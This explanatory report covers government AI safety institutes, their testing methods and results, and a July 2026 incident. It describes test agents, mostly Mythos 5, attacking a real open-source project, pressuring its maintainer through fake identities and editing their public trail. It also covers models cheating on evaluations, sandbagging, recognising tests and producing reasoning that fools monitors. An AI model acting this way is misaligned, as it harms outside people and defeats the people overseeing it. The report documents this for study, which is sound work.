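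The centre was also weak because no one in the federal government had to listen to its staff, and a larger budget would not have changed that. They had little influence on the administration's decisions in June about Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although Fall was reportedly briefed on what Anthropic's model could do and his office seems to have tested it.

### A third name, and a move towards the White House

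In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. So in October CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human. In American government documents it now means any kind of AI, so readers can't infer anything from the new name about the models the centre tests.

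The instructions changed very little with the new name. "SI" replaced "AI", and "NIST staff" replaced a reference to NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. The centre's publications changed more. In October it issued NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation* (2026), a guide for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The guide defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions without being instructed to and, in doing so, breaks through limits set by its operator. Its ten practices include building technical controls, monitoring agents and shutting down unwanted activity. It also advises developers to check and strengthen containment before they restart an agent. All ten practices are voluntary, including notifying the government, so companies can choose not to report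 an incident.

This is close to the loss-of-control research that the 2025 instructions had left out. NIST also plans a group of developers and evaluators to discuss how to monitor and contain agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. On 24 November the centre published another draft guide, on measuring "uplift", or how much further people get with a task when AI helps them. The guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is open for comment until 22 February 2027.

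The centre's place in government was changing at the same time. On 12 October the news website The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the official reason was that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick himself had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage the centre. On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two former officials, reported that the White House arrangement was informal. This arrangement is probably the same change at a later stage, though neither report confirms this.

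Critics fear that the centre will lose its independence, and told the Associated Press that political appointees might alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. After Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of AI policy, Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, thought that treating model safety as a matter of national security favoured secrecy and pushed aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

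Others think the centre could gain prominence, and perhaps money. Its troubles in June partly support them, because it was a technical office several layers down in the Commerce Department, with good evidence but little influence. Britain's example is encouraging. Its institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July and received more money within months, and Leung advises the prime minister.

But the British institute moved openly, with a minister who answers to Parliament for it, and it kept publishing. CAISSI's staff got new bosses through an informal arrangement that the White House would not discuss in detail with the Associated Press. One was to be Cairncross, who had stopped their reports. Critics are right about the danger, although they may overestimate how much independence the centre had left. The White House had already removed its director and kept much of its work from the public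 while it still formally answered to the Commerce Department. Closer ties might give its findings more weight inside government, but they don't make it easier for the public to learn what those findings are.

The arrangement may change. In November Trump named Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to lead the national cyber director's office, according to JNS's *Pentagon’s Kirsten Davies to lead White House cyber office*. On 8 November the centre still had only an acting director and a $10 million appropriation. In early December its newest entries on NIST's AI news page were the two guidance documents, and the latest model assessment there was the July report on Kimi K3.

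## How do the institutes of other countries differ?

Most of the governments that followed Britain and the United States attached their institutes to an existing body, such as a university centre, a research laboratory or a ministry. These institutes are generally small and work mainly on evaluation methods, standards, local languages and AI products already in use. There is little evidence that they test frontier models before release.

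The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten members of the institutes' international network: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. India has an institute but is not a member. The funding and staff figures in the table for South Korea, Canada and the EU date from 2024, and South Korea's were only planned.

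| Country | Founded | Host | Money, and staff where known | Main task | An output of 2025 or 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | IPA, a government technology agency | ¥8.8 billion in a one-off budget for 2025–26; about 30 staff | Guides, standards and evaluation methods | Free software for testing AI systems (September 2025) |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | S$50 million from 2022 for the whole host centre | Research on testing, safe design and AI-generated content | Led a joint test of AI agents on data leaks and fraud (July 2025) |
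| South Korea | November 2024 | ETRI, a state research institute | 10–20 billion won a year; about 30 staff | Evaluation, policy and safety research | Evaluation of Kakao's Kanana Essence 1.5 (December 2025) |
| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a ministry | C$50 million over five years | Safety research, partly through a research institute | Research agenda on AI-generated content, with Australia (July 2025) |
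| France | January 2025 | None of its own; a federation of state bodies | Relies on its members' staff | Evaluation and security of AI | Best-practice guidance, shared with the rest of the network (July 2026) |
| India | January 2025 (announced) | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Possibly 200 million rupees to start | Research suited to Indian languages and society | Projects on deepfakes and bias with academic partners (2025) |
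| Australia | November 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | A$29.9 million over four years | Advice to government on AI risks | Research agenda with Canada, from the department before the institute existed (July 2025) |
| EU (AI Office) | May 2024 | European Commission | €46.5 million at launch | Enforcing the AI Act | Code of practice for general-purpose models (July 2025) |

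### Japan's coordinating secretariat

Japan's institute, J-AISI, is mainly a secretariat that coordinates the work of other organizations. Twelve ministries and agencies and five research and technical bodies take part, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026). The Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews policy, and a steering committee under the institute's director assesses projects. The staff work inside the IPA. The director, Akiko Murakami, is also group chief data officer of the insurance company Sompo.

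The design links the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) to most of the government but gives it little capacity of its own. Its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) calls it a "virtual organization". The bodies involved follow different rules on handling information, and the layers of governance slow it down. Limits on civil service pay also make it hard to recruit.

*AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), the Japanese Cabinet Office's April draft plan for strengthening J-AISI, said that the institute could not build evaluation tools or evaluate models by itself. The institute used the national laboratories' results but did not direct their work, and it did not check models for hidden backdoors or for attempts to steer users' opinions. The plan attributed these limits to a shortage of people and money, and concluded that the institute had ended up only writing guides for companies.

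In September 2025, Japan's institute, J-AISI, released software with test data and source code that companies can adapt to their own systems. It has also published guidance on responding to AI incidents, which is useful to a hospital or bank that will never train a model. But according to the Cabinet Office, J-AISI paid NEC and other contractors to develop an automatic testing tool, then released it under its own name. Releasing the tool therefore does not show that the institute has the specialists to run difficult tests.

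Japan's government has started to give its institute more money. J-AISI received ¥380 million in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2024 and ¥8.8 billion in the next one. At the exchange rate in the Cabinet Office's plan, the second sum is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the British institute's budget for 2025–26. It is not an annual budget, though, and some of it will pay another laboratory to study the safety of robots that work alongside people. In December 2025 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told ministers to aim for 200 staff, to match Britain. The Cabinet Office plans to reach 60 first and then 100, and it asked ministries to lend the institute 13 officials to help it reach 60.

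The new staff are meant to do different work. The *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), a June draft from Japan's Cabinet Office, would have J-AISI evaluate high-performance models for threats to national security, including their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The draft revises a plan only six months old. Computer Weekly linked the quick revision to the arrival of models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws.

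The governing Liberal Democratic Party wants developers around the world to ask J-AISI for an evaluation before they release a frontier model. So far the institute has a memorandum with Anthropic, signed in October 2025. The Cabinet Office lists the memorandum's main points as sharing information about evaluations, developing tests together and exchanging views on where the technology is going, but does not list access to unreleased models.

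### Institutes inside research bodies

Singapore made an existing university centre its AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU) studies technologies that help people trust digital systems, and the government named it the national institute on 22 May 2024, according to NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). The centre's *About Us* page puts its funding at S$50 million from October 2022. That grant predates the institute and also pays for work outside AI safety, although published comparisons sometimes treat it as the institute's budget.

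The Digital Trust Centre works with the Infocomm Media Development Authority, the state body in charge of digital policy, so researchers can stay at a university while officials turn their results into policy. The centre lists testing, safe model design, checks on AI-generated content, and governance as its first areas of interest.

An early comparison, the Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, suggested that governments that built new institutes would move faster than those that reused existing bodies. It noted Singapore as an exception, since it had reused an existing body but had already red-teamed a frontier model. Japan has since become another exception, because its institute was new but slow to develop its own testing. Having researchers on staff and equipment they can use seems to matter more than being a new organisation.

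South Korea's institute is a branch of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a large state laboratory. It began with eight people on loan from ETRI, and its first director planned for a staff of about 30, according to *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"* in The Asia Business Daily. The newspaper also reported a view that belonging to ETRI had left the institute short of people for international work. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reported that the director expected funding to rise sharply in 2026 and would use the increase to expand testing.

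The Korean institute has a basis in law, unlike the British and American ones. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, provides for a safety institute to study risks, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*. This would make it harder for a minister to abolish or redirect the institute by announcement alone. Its director has nevertheless insisted that it is not a regulator.

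The first published evaluation by South Korea's institute came in December 2025. The science ministry announced that Kanana Essence 1.5, a model from the Korean company Kakao, had scored higher on several safety tests than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from 2024, so the result shows little about how Kanana compared with the best models available that December. Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026) reported that the institute had evaluated 42 models by August 2026, all after their release.

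### Federations, hubs and ministries

France's National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) is a federation of existing bodies with relevant skills, including the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory LNE, and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. Inria and LNE were already working together on an AI evaluation centre in 2024. France could therefore start quickly without creating a new agency. The drawback, much as in Japan, is that each member has its own budget and priorities.

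India calls its design "hub and spoke". The hub is part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme for developing and spreading AI, and universities and other partners do the research. After consulting companies, universities and campaign groups in October 2024, the electronics ministry decided that the institute should concentrate on standards and on identifying risks and harm, and stay out of regulation. Ministers want it to use Indian data and reflect the country's many languages and cultures. Working through partners is a cheap way to reach many researchers, but the institute's initial budget of 200 million rupees, roughly $2 million, would not pay for much testing of frontier models.

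Canada and Australia put their institutes inside ministries. Canada's also works with the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which supports academic research. The Canadian institute's funding averages C$10 million a year, and the Australian institute's averages about A$7.5 million.

Australia took part in international work well before it had an institute. In July 2025, Canada and Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources led the publication of a research agenda on the risks of AI-generated content. For that month's joint tests of AI agents, the department relied on four outside organisations, including the national science agency's data unit and a university. The new institute can give such work a permanent staff, but Australia's example shows that a country with good researchers to call on can contribute without an institute.

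### Why few of them test unreleased models

One obstacle is getting access to the leading models, most of which are made by American companies. Each extra tester gives these companies more work and adds another possible source of leaks. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access, according to a letter from UK AISI's director that Kelly quotes. If UK AISI could not get the model after years of working with Anthropic, an institute with 30 staff had little chance.

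But access cannot be the whole explanation, because South Korea has its own developers and still had not evaluated any Korean model before launch. Money Today blamed the lack of any system or procedure for doing so, and contrasted this with American tests that it described as compulsory. The American tests are actually voluntary, which makes the comparison worse for Korea, because a government can ask a domestic company for early access without a new law.

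Testing also requires equipment and, for weapons risks, access to state secrets. Japan's Cabinet Office noted that other countries' institutes had dedicated test systems and computing power, which J-AISI lacked. Japan plans to use its security clearance system as J-AISI takes on more sensitive work, but this will be difficult in an organisation whose members follow different rules for handling information.

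Japan also has good reason to test for different faults, because a model that behaves well in English may give bad advice about Japanese law or miss an insult that any Japanese reader would recognise. One of J-AISI's partners, the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), is working with the cloud company Sakura Internet and the AI developer Preferred Networks to build a system that finds such faults. According to Mynavi News' *さくらインターネット、PFN、NICTが生成AIの「能動的評価基盤」社会実装へ、変化するリスクを継続評価* (2026), the three organisations worry that foreign models will spread through Japan before anyone has properly checked their safety there.

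A common problem with tests is that, if the questions never change, a developer can train a model on them and get a high score without making it safer. To avoid this, one part of NICT's system generates large numbers of new, risky prompts and evaluates the answers, with an explanation. Another part compares a model's statements with a large collection of web pages to find possible errors and bias. Sakura Internet hopes to start running the system in the next fiscal year. Testers in London or Washington are unlikely to do this work for Japan, so it is more useful than a seventh or eighth test of the same model's hacking skills.

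Economic policy has the same effect. Most of these governments want their people to use AI sooner and their companies to sell more of it. The Korea AI Safety Institute says part of its purpose is to help domestic companies compete and enter the global market. The Cabinet Office's draft purpose for J-AISI is to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Standards help because companies can use them to reassure buyers abroad. J-AISI staff help run international committees on AI standards, and a researcher at ETRI proposed an international standard for testing AI systems that generate text.

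An institute can both help companies and test them, up to a point. A manufacturer may well want an independent laboratory to find a fault before its customers do. But an institute that is supposed to promote domestic AI also has a reason to test it leniently. In the Korean ministry's first evaluation, a local model came out ahead of two ageing foreign ones, which raises the question of who chose the comparison.

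The smaller institutes could reasonably leave the testing of frontier models to Britain and the United States as long as those two did it and shared their findings. That became less certain in 2026, when the White House stopped most of the American centre's publications and Anthropic withheld a model from the British institute. Japan's plan to build its own testing capacity is a sensible response, although having a laboratory does not guarantee access to the models. Japan's work will still be broader than Britain's, because its Cabinet Office's roadmap includes evaluations of deepfakes and copyright infringement as well as of whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons.

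### China's counterpart, and Kenya

The China AI Safety and Development Association presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes. It began in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit, as a coalition of existing organisations. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

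The association's main job has been to represent Chinese expertise abroad and give foreign researchers and officials someone to talk to. Some of its members test models and write standards, but they did so before it existed. Its structure is closest to that of INESIA, since both bring together organisations that keep doing their own work. But the French government created INESIA as its national institute, while the Chinese association is a looser group with official support and no clear authority to speak for the state. It is therefore a useful contact for other institutes, but foreign governments still have to seek commitments from the Chinese government directly.

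China is also outside the international network. In July 2025 its government proposed a different forum, a World AI Cooperation Organization with headquarters in Shanghai, according to the Cabinet Office's plan for J-AISI.

Kenya, by contrast, is the network's only African member and has no known institute. A list by the Japan AI Safety Institute gives founding dates for other members' institutes or equivalent bodies, but for Kenya it records only that the country takes part. Australia's industry department did not name Kenya among the members at the network's Vancouver meeting in July 2025, though Japanese officials exchanged views with Kenyan counterparts during the following year. Kenya's government has not announced a budget, a host or a testing programme.

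## How does an institute test a model?

The British institute has published more about its methods than any other. In autumn 2024, it and the American institute jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released the model on 22 October. They published their results on 19 November, and outsiders can follow the test almost from start to finish.

### From access to publication

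The American institute had signed its access agreement with Anthropic that August. Under such agreements, the model usually stays on the developer's computers, while the institute's software sends it prompts over the internet and records the answers. Testers cannot examine every new model, so in its first year the AI Security Institute focused on those it expected to be at the frontier.

The institutes tested Claude in four areas: biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. In February 2024, the British AI Safety Institute was still planning to cover autonomous systems and effects on society as well.

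An institute does most of the work before the model arrives. The AI Security Institute spent thousands of hours in its first year building sets of tests it could reuse on many models. Reusing tests also lets an institute compare models. The institutes compared the new Claude with its predecessor and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, because a government needs to know how much a new model adds to what people can already get.

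Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*. A model that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with clearer instructions, better tools or more time. In 2026 AISI reported that raising the usual caps on computing power changed how well AI agents scored and how fast the field seemed to be improving. A government that relies on tests with a low cap may therefore underestimate the current model and expect the next advance later than it comes.

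Scoring is easy when a task has one right answer, such as hidden text that the model can reach only by breaking into a machine. Longer answers need an expert or a second AI model to grade them. Even a clear score can mislead, because a model may find the answer without using the skill being tested. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. Its staff therefore also examine transcripts, the step-by-step records of what a model wrote and did.

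The institute passes its findings to the developer, which can then strengthen the model's safeguards before release, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. The public waits longer for the findings. The Claude report came out four weeks after the model, and the institutes called their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. They also tested OpenAI's o1 before release that year and published their report 13 days after the launch.

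### Why testers want the safeguards off

If a model refuses to help a tester break into a network, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not how skilled it is. That skill still matters, because an attacker may find a way round the safeguards or steal the model and remove them.

Developers therefore give trusted testers a less protected version. Filters, known as *classifiers*, are separate from the model, so a developer can switch them off for one customer. If the model itself has been trained to refuse, the developer has to supply a different version with little or no refusal training.

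Anthropic says it is standard to run models without their cyber safeguards in cybersecurity evaluations. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the British institute also gave models access to the open internet, because a capable human attacker would have it. The results are therefore estimates of the most a model could do. Testing this way also means the institute is running a more dangerous system than the one on sale.

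### The main kinds of test

*Question sets* are the cheapest kind of test and give testers a rough picture of a model's knowledge within hours. But a model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still be poor at helping someone through an experiment that keeps going wrong.

In an *agent task*, the model has to act by using tools, for example to run commands on a computer. Many of the cyber tasks are "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model has to find hidden text. The institute has also built agent tasks to test the separate skills a model would need to copy itself without help.

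A *cyber range* such as Zero Energy joins many such tasks in a simulated network. A model that can carry out each step of an attack may still lose track of what it has learned or spend hours on a dead end. Ranges therefore provide better evidence about whole attacks than single challenges do, but they are slow to build and easy to misconfigure.

Some studies test people instead. Researchers divide volunteers at random into two groups, give only one group an AI model, and compare how well each group does. The difference is the *uplift*, the subject of NIST's November 2026 draft guide. For dangerous subjects, researchers can substitute harmless tasks that need similar skills. These studies are the most direct test of whether AI would help a novice do harm. But recruiting and observing people takes a long time, and developers may have replaced the model with a better one by the end of a large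 study.

When specialists *red-team* safeguards, they leave the protections on and try to make the model help with requests it should refuse. They record how much time and skill this takes and whether the answers would be useful in practice. They also look for a *universal jailbreak*, a single method that works across many kinds of harmful request, because an attacker who has one doesn't need a new method for each request. The developer can then fix the weakness and ask the testers to try again. If they fail the second time, the safeguards have become harder to break, but someone with more time might still break them.

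A newer group of tests looks at *alignment*. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* described these tests as still at an early stage. They are harder to design than tests of ability, because testers have to find out whether a model will misbehave when it gets the chance, and a model that could misbehave may not do so while somebody is watching.

### Inspect

The British institute runs its evaluations on Inspect, software it wrote and then released in 2024 for anyone to use and modify. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The *dataset* contains the tasks, with correct answers where there are any. The *solver* determines how the model works on each task, which can mean answering one prompt or spending hours with a set of tools. The *scorer* grades the result. Since the parts are separate, a tester can give the same tasks to another model by changing one setting, or keep the model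 and improve its tools to see how much the score rises.

Inspect can also run an agent's commands in a *sandbox*, an enclosed computing environment that keeps the agent away from the tester's other systems. AISI added dozens of ready-made tests in November 2024 and a set of sandboxing tools in August 2025. It has since released Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing transcripts, which can be too long for a person to read in full.

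Users outside government include METR, the American non-profit formerly called ARC Evals, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Shared software makes it much easier for one organisation to rerun another's test and check whether a surprising result holds. It doesn't help when a government keeps a test secret, because outsiders have the software but not the tasks.

### What thirty failures prove

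Suppose that a model attempts a task 30 times and fails every time. Let *p* be its true success rate, the share of attempts that would succeed if the testers could go on for ever. The chance of failing once is 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that none affects another, the chance of failing all 30 is (1 − *p*)³⁰. To find the highest success rate that the testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

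(1 − *p*)³⁰ = 0.05

1 − *p* = 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.905

*p* ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

A model that succeeds in almost 10% of attempts still has a 5% chance of failing 30 times in a row. Dividing three by the number of attempts approximates that success rate, here giving 10%.

A 9.5% success rate is high for an attacker who can keep trying, because seven attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the testers would need 299 attempts, all of them failures. That is manageable for a question that takes a few seconds, but would take a very long time on a range like Zero Energy, where the fastest successful attack took more than five hours.

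Successes prove more than failures do. By the same method, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 attempts put its true success rate on Zero Energy above about 78%. Even one success proves that a model can do the task, provided it didn't cheat. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) calls this a lower bound on the model's abilities, since the model may be able to do more.

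Thirty failures are even weaker evidence if the test was faulty. If a broken tool stops every attempt, testers learn no more from 300 failures than from one. The calculation also applies only to that task, with those tools and that amount of computing power. Testers can fairly report that the model failed all 30 attempts, but before calling it incapable, they should at least read the transcripts for near misses, allow more computing power, and check whether it can do easier versions of the task.

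### What the tests can miss

Outside testers usually have little time with a new model and little technical information about it, which makes a dangerous ability easier to overlook. Models can also do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In 2025, AISI tried ten ways of detecting it in an exercise that set teams of researchers against each other.

Another difficulty is that models increasingly recognise tests. In April 2026 the institute described putting an AI agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, with measures to hide where it was. The agent still named the institute, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

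A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most in tests of behaviour. A model that thinks nothing around it is real may act more recklessly than it would in ordinary use, while one that suspects an alignment test may behave better than usual. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found signs of both problems. In their simulated cyber challenges, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 but were much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

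*Under the radar?*, a July 2024 report from the Ada Lovelace Institute, concluded that evaluations alone could not establish that a model was safe. Jones, Hardalupas and Agnew based it on interviews with specialists from AI companies, universities and campaign groups. A central point was that even a perfect laboratory test would not predict harm in use, because a model's effect on people depends on the product built around it, who uses it and what for. The report also warned that developers could train models on the test questions or pick tests that made their models look good, and that outside evaluators relied on companies for access.

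The British institute has since done more work on how people use AI. It has studied what voters learn from chatbots and analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use. In June 2026 it released a test in five languages of whether AI systems disclose that they are AI, with questions based on how real users ask. It also builds its own ranges, which makes it harder for developers to train a model on the answers.

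Two of the criticisms still stand. Access remains voluntary in Britain, and the most prominent tests still examine models in laboratories rather than the products that hospitals or banks buy. The worry about gaming, which in 2024 was mainly about companies, has become more serious because testers now also have to watch for models that cheat or recognise that they are being tested.

### The July 2026 incident

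On the morning of 28 July 2026, the institute's security team noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff were comparing a new cyber range with an older one, using seven models in 122 runs. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert, then found that agents in 10 of the runs had taken 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

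In the worst case, an agent using Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a website for sharing and developing software. This was an attempted *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target may later install. The agent created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

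One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. This is alarming, and it also makes the statistics less reliable, because attempts are not independent when one agent helps another.

AISI found that no harm had resulted, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The agents had used internet access that the institute gave them for downloading tools, and had not escaped from their sandbox. The institute had not told them to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable unless it went beyond its limits. The mistake explains only part of the misbehaviour, which also occurred in runs where agents had everything they needed. Nobody was monitoring the runs live, and the activity had begun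 on 25 July, three days before the alert.

On 23 October, the institute published an investigation by Järviniemi and colleagues into whether Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken a real person for part of the exercise, as its written reasoning suggested. An agent on a long task regularly condenses its earlier work into a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was real and unconnected to the test. They then let the model continue, with another AI system simulating the internet. Separately, they asked Mythos 5 direct questions about the maintainer.

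With about four additions, Mythos 5 would usually answer that an attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs, so the lack of an explicit ban in July looks like a serious omission.

Järviniemi and colleagues concluded that the model probably engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that let it finish the task. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, 90% of its answers cited a file written for an AI coding assistant as evidence of a simulation, although many human programmers keep such files in their projects. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument like this one, all supporting the view that the target was simulated. That pattern is hard to explain as simple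 confusion, but the researchers are cautious about the cause because they had no detailed information about how Anthropic trained the model.

Reasoning of this kind could also get past the automated safety monitors that developers commonly use to read what a model writes as it works. A monitor may accept a confident but false explanation that the target is not real. Anthropic found that, for this reason, its own monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident.

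Other models did similar things, but less often. The researchers built 100 simulated challenges and counted how often each of eight models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and two of them never did. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the test was still going when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

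In Anthropic's own replays of the July incident, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Other models misbehaved much more in the British replays, probably in part because those replays started when the attack was already under way. The results suggest that Mythos 5 was unusually likely to start such an attack, and that many models will continue one that they find in their own notes.

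The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It also searched some 40,000 transcripts of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed, as iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported. By 1 October it was ready to resume most testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring runs as they happen, and reviewed its test designs.

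Staff must now justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default. This is sensible, but it makes the tests a little less realistic, because real attackers have the internet and a model without it may score lower than it would with access. The institute also promised extra checks that its tasks are set up correctly and that a model can solve them by the intended route. Setup errors are hard to eliminate, though, and two months later the institute had to report the misconfigured router in Zero Energy.

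## What have the tests found?

The joint British and American tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in late 2024 are now useful mainly as a record of how much less capable models were then. At that time, no model could complete a cyber task the British institute rated expert-level. By April 2026, one model completed such tasks 73% of the time.

Most of the public results since then are British. The broadest collection is AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 after two years of testing more than 30 systems. It covers models released up to October 2025 and shows how quickly the field is moving. It does not name most of the models, so readers cannot tell which developer has the most dangerous one or the weakest safeguards.

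### Cyberattacks

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. An apprentice has one to three years of professional experience, and an expert has at least ten. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice-level tasks. By 2025 they averaged 50%, and AISI had tested the first model that could complete at least one expert-level task.

These figures probably understate what the models could do. When AISI's staff spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions they gave one leading model, its success rate rose by nearly ten percentage points. The model also needed only about 13% as many *tokens* as before to reach a 25% success rate. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and the number used largely determines what a test costs.

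The institute also tracks a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it can complete at a chosen rate of success. Testers measure length by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the time horizon for cyber tasks was doubling every eight months. Three months later it put the figure at 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, as it reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

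Because growth is exponential, this revision to the doubling time makes a large difference. If the time horizon doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(24/*d*) over two years. An eight-month doubling time gives three doublings, or eightfold growth. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives just over five doublings, or about 34-fold growth.

Others have made similar estimates. METR, the non-profit evaluator, measures time horizons for software tasks. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, measured time horizons for cyberattacks with ten security professionals, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

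| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over two years |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | 8 months | 8-fold |
| Lyptus Research, since 2024 | 5.7 months | about 19-fold |
| AISI, February 2026 | 4.7 months | about 34-fold |
| AISI, February 2026, leaving out any one model | 4.1 to 5.0 months | about 58-fold to 28-fold |
| METR, software tasks, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | about 52-fold |

AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. At these rates, that would rise to about two hours (eightfold growth) or about nine hours (34-fold growth) by September 2027. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was already completing all six of the institute's tasks of eight hours or more, every time. The comparison exaggerates the pace a little, because Sonnet 4.5 was not among the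 very best models at cyber tasks when it came out.

The exact doubling time is uncertain. AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Its longest task takes 12 hours, so the test is almost too easy to measure the newest models. AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, partly because without a limit the success rates would be too high to calculate a time horizon. But three groups using different tasks all found a doubling time of less than six months, so the eight-month figure now looks too long.

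When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it considered the model dangerous enough to start a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. Epoch AI noted in a review of the public evidence that sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. An outside test was valuable because a developer's warning about its own product is also good advertising.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level tasks. The institute also tested it on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

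A later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version. It also solved Cooling Tower, a second range that the earlier version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts, a model that succeeds three times could have a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, so the improvement on The Last Ones could be luck. Solving Cooling Tower for the first time is better evidence that the model had improved.

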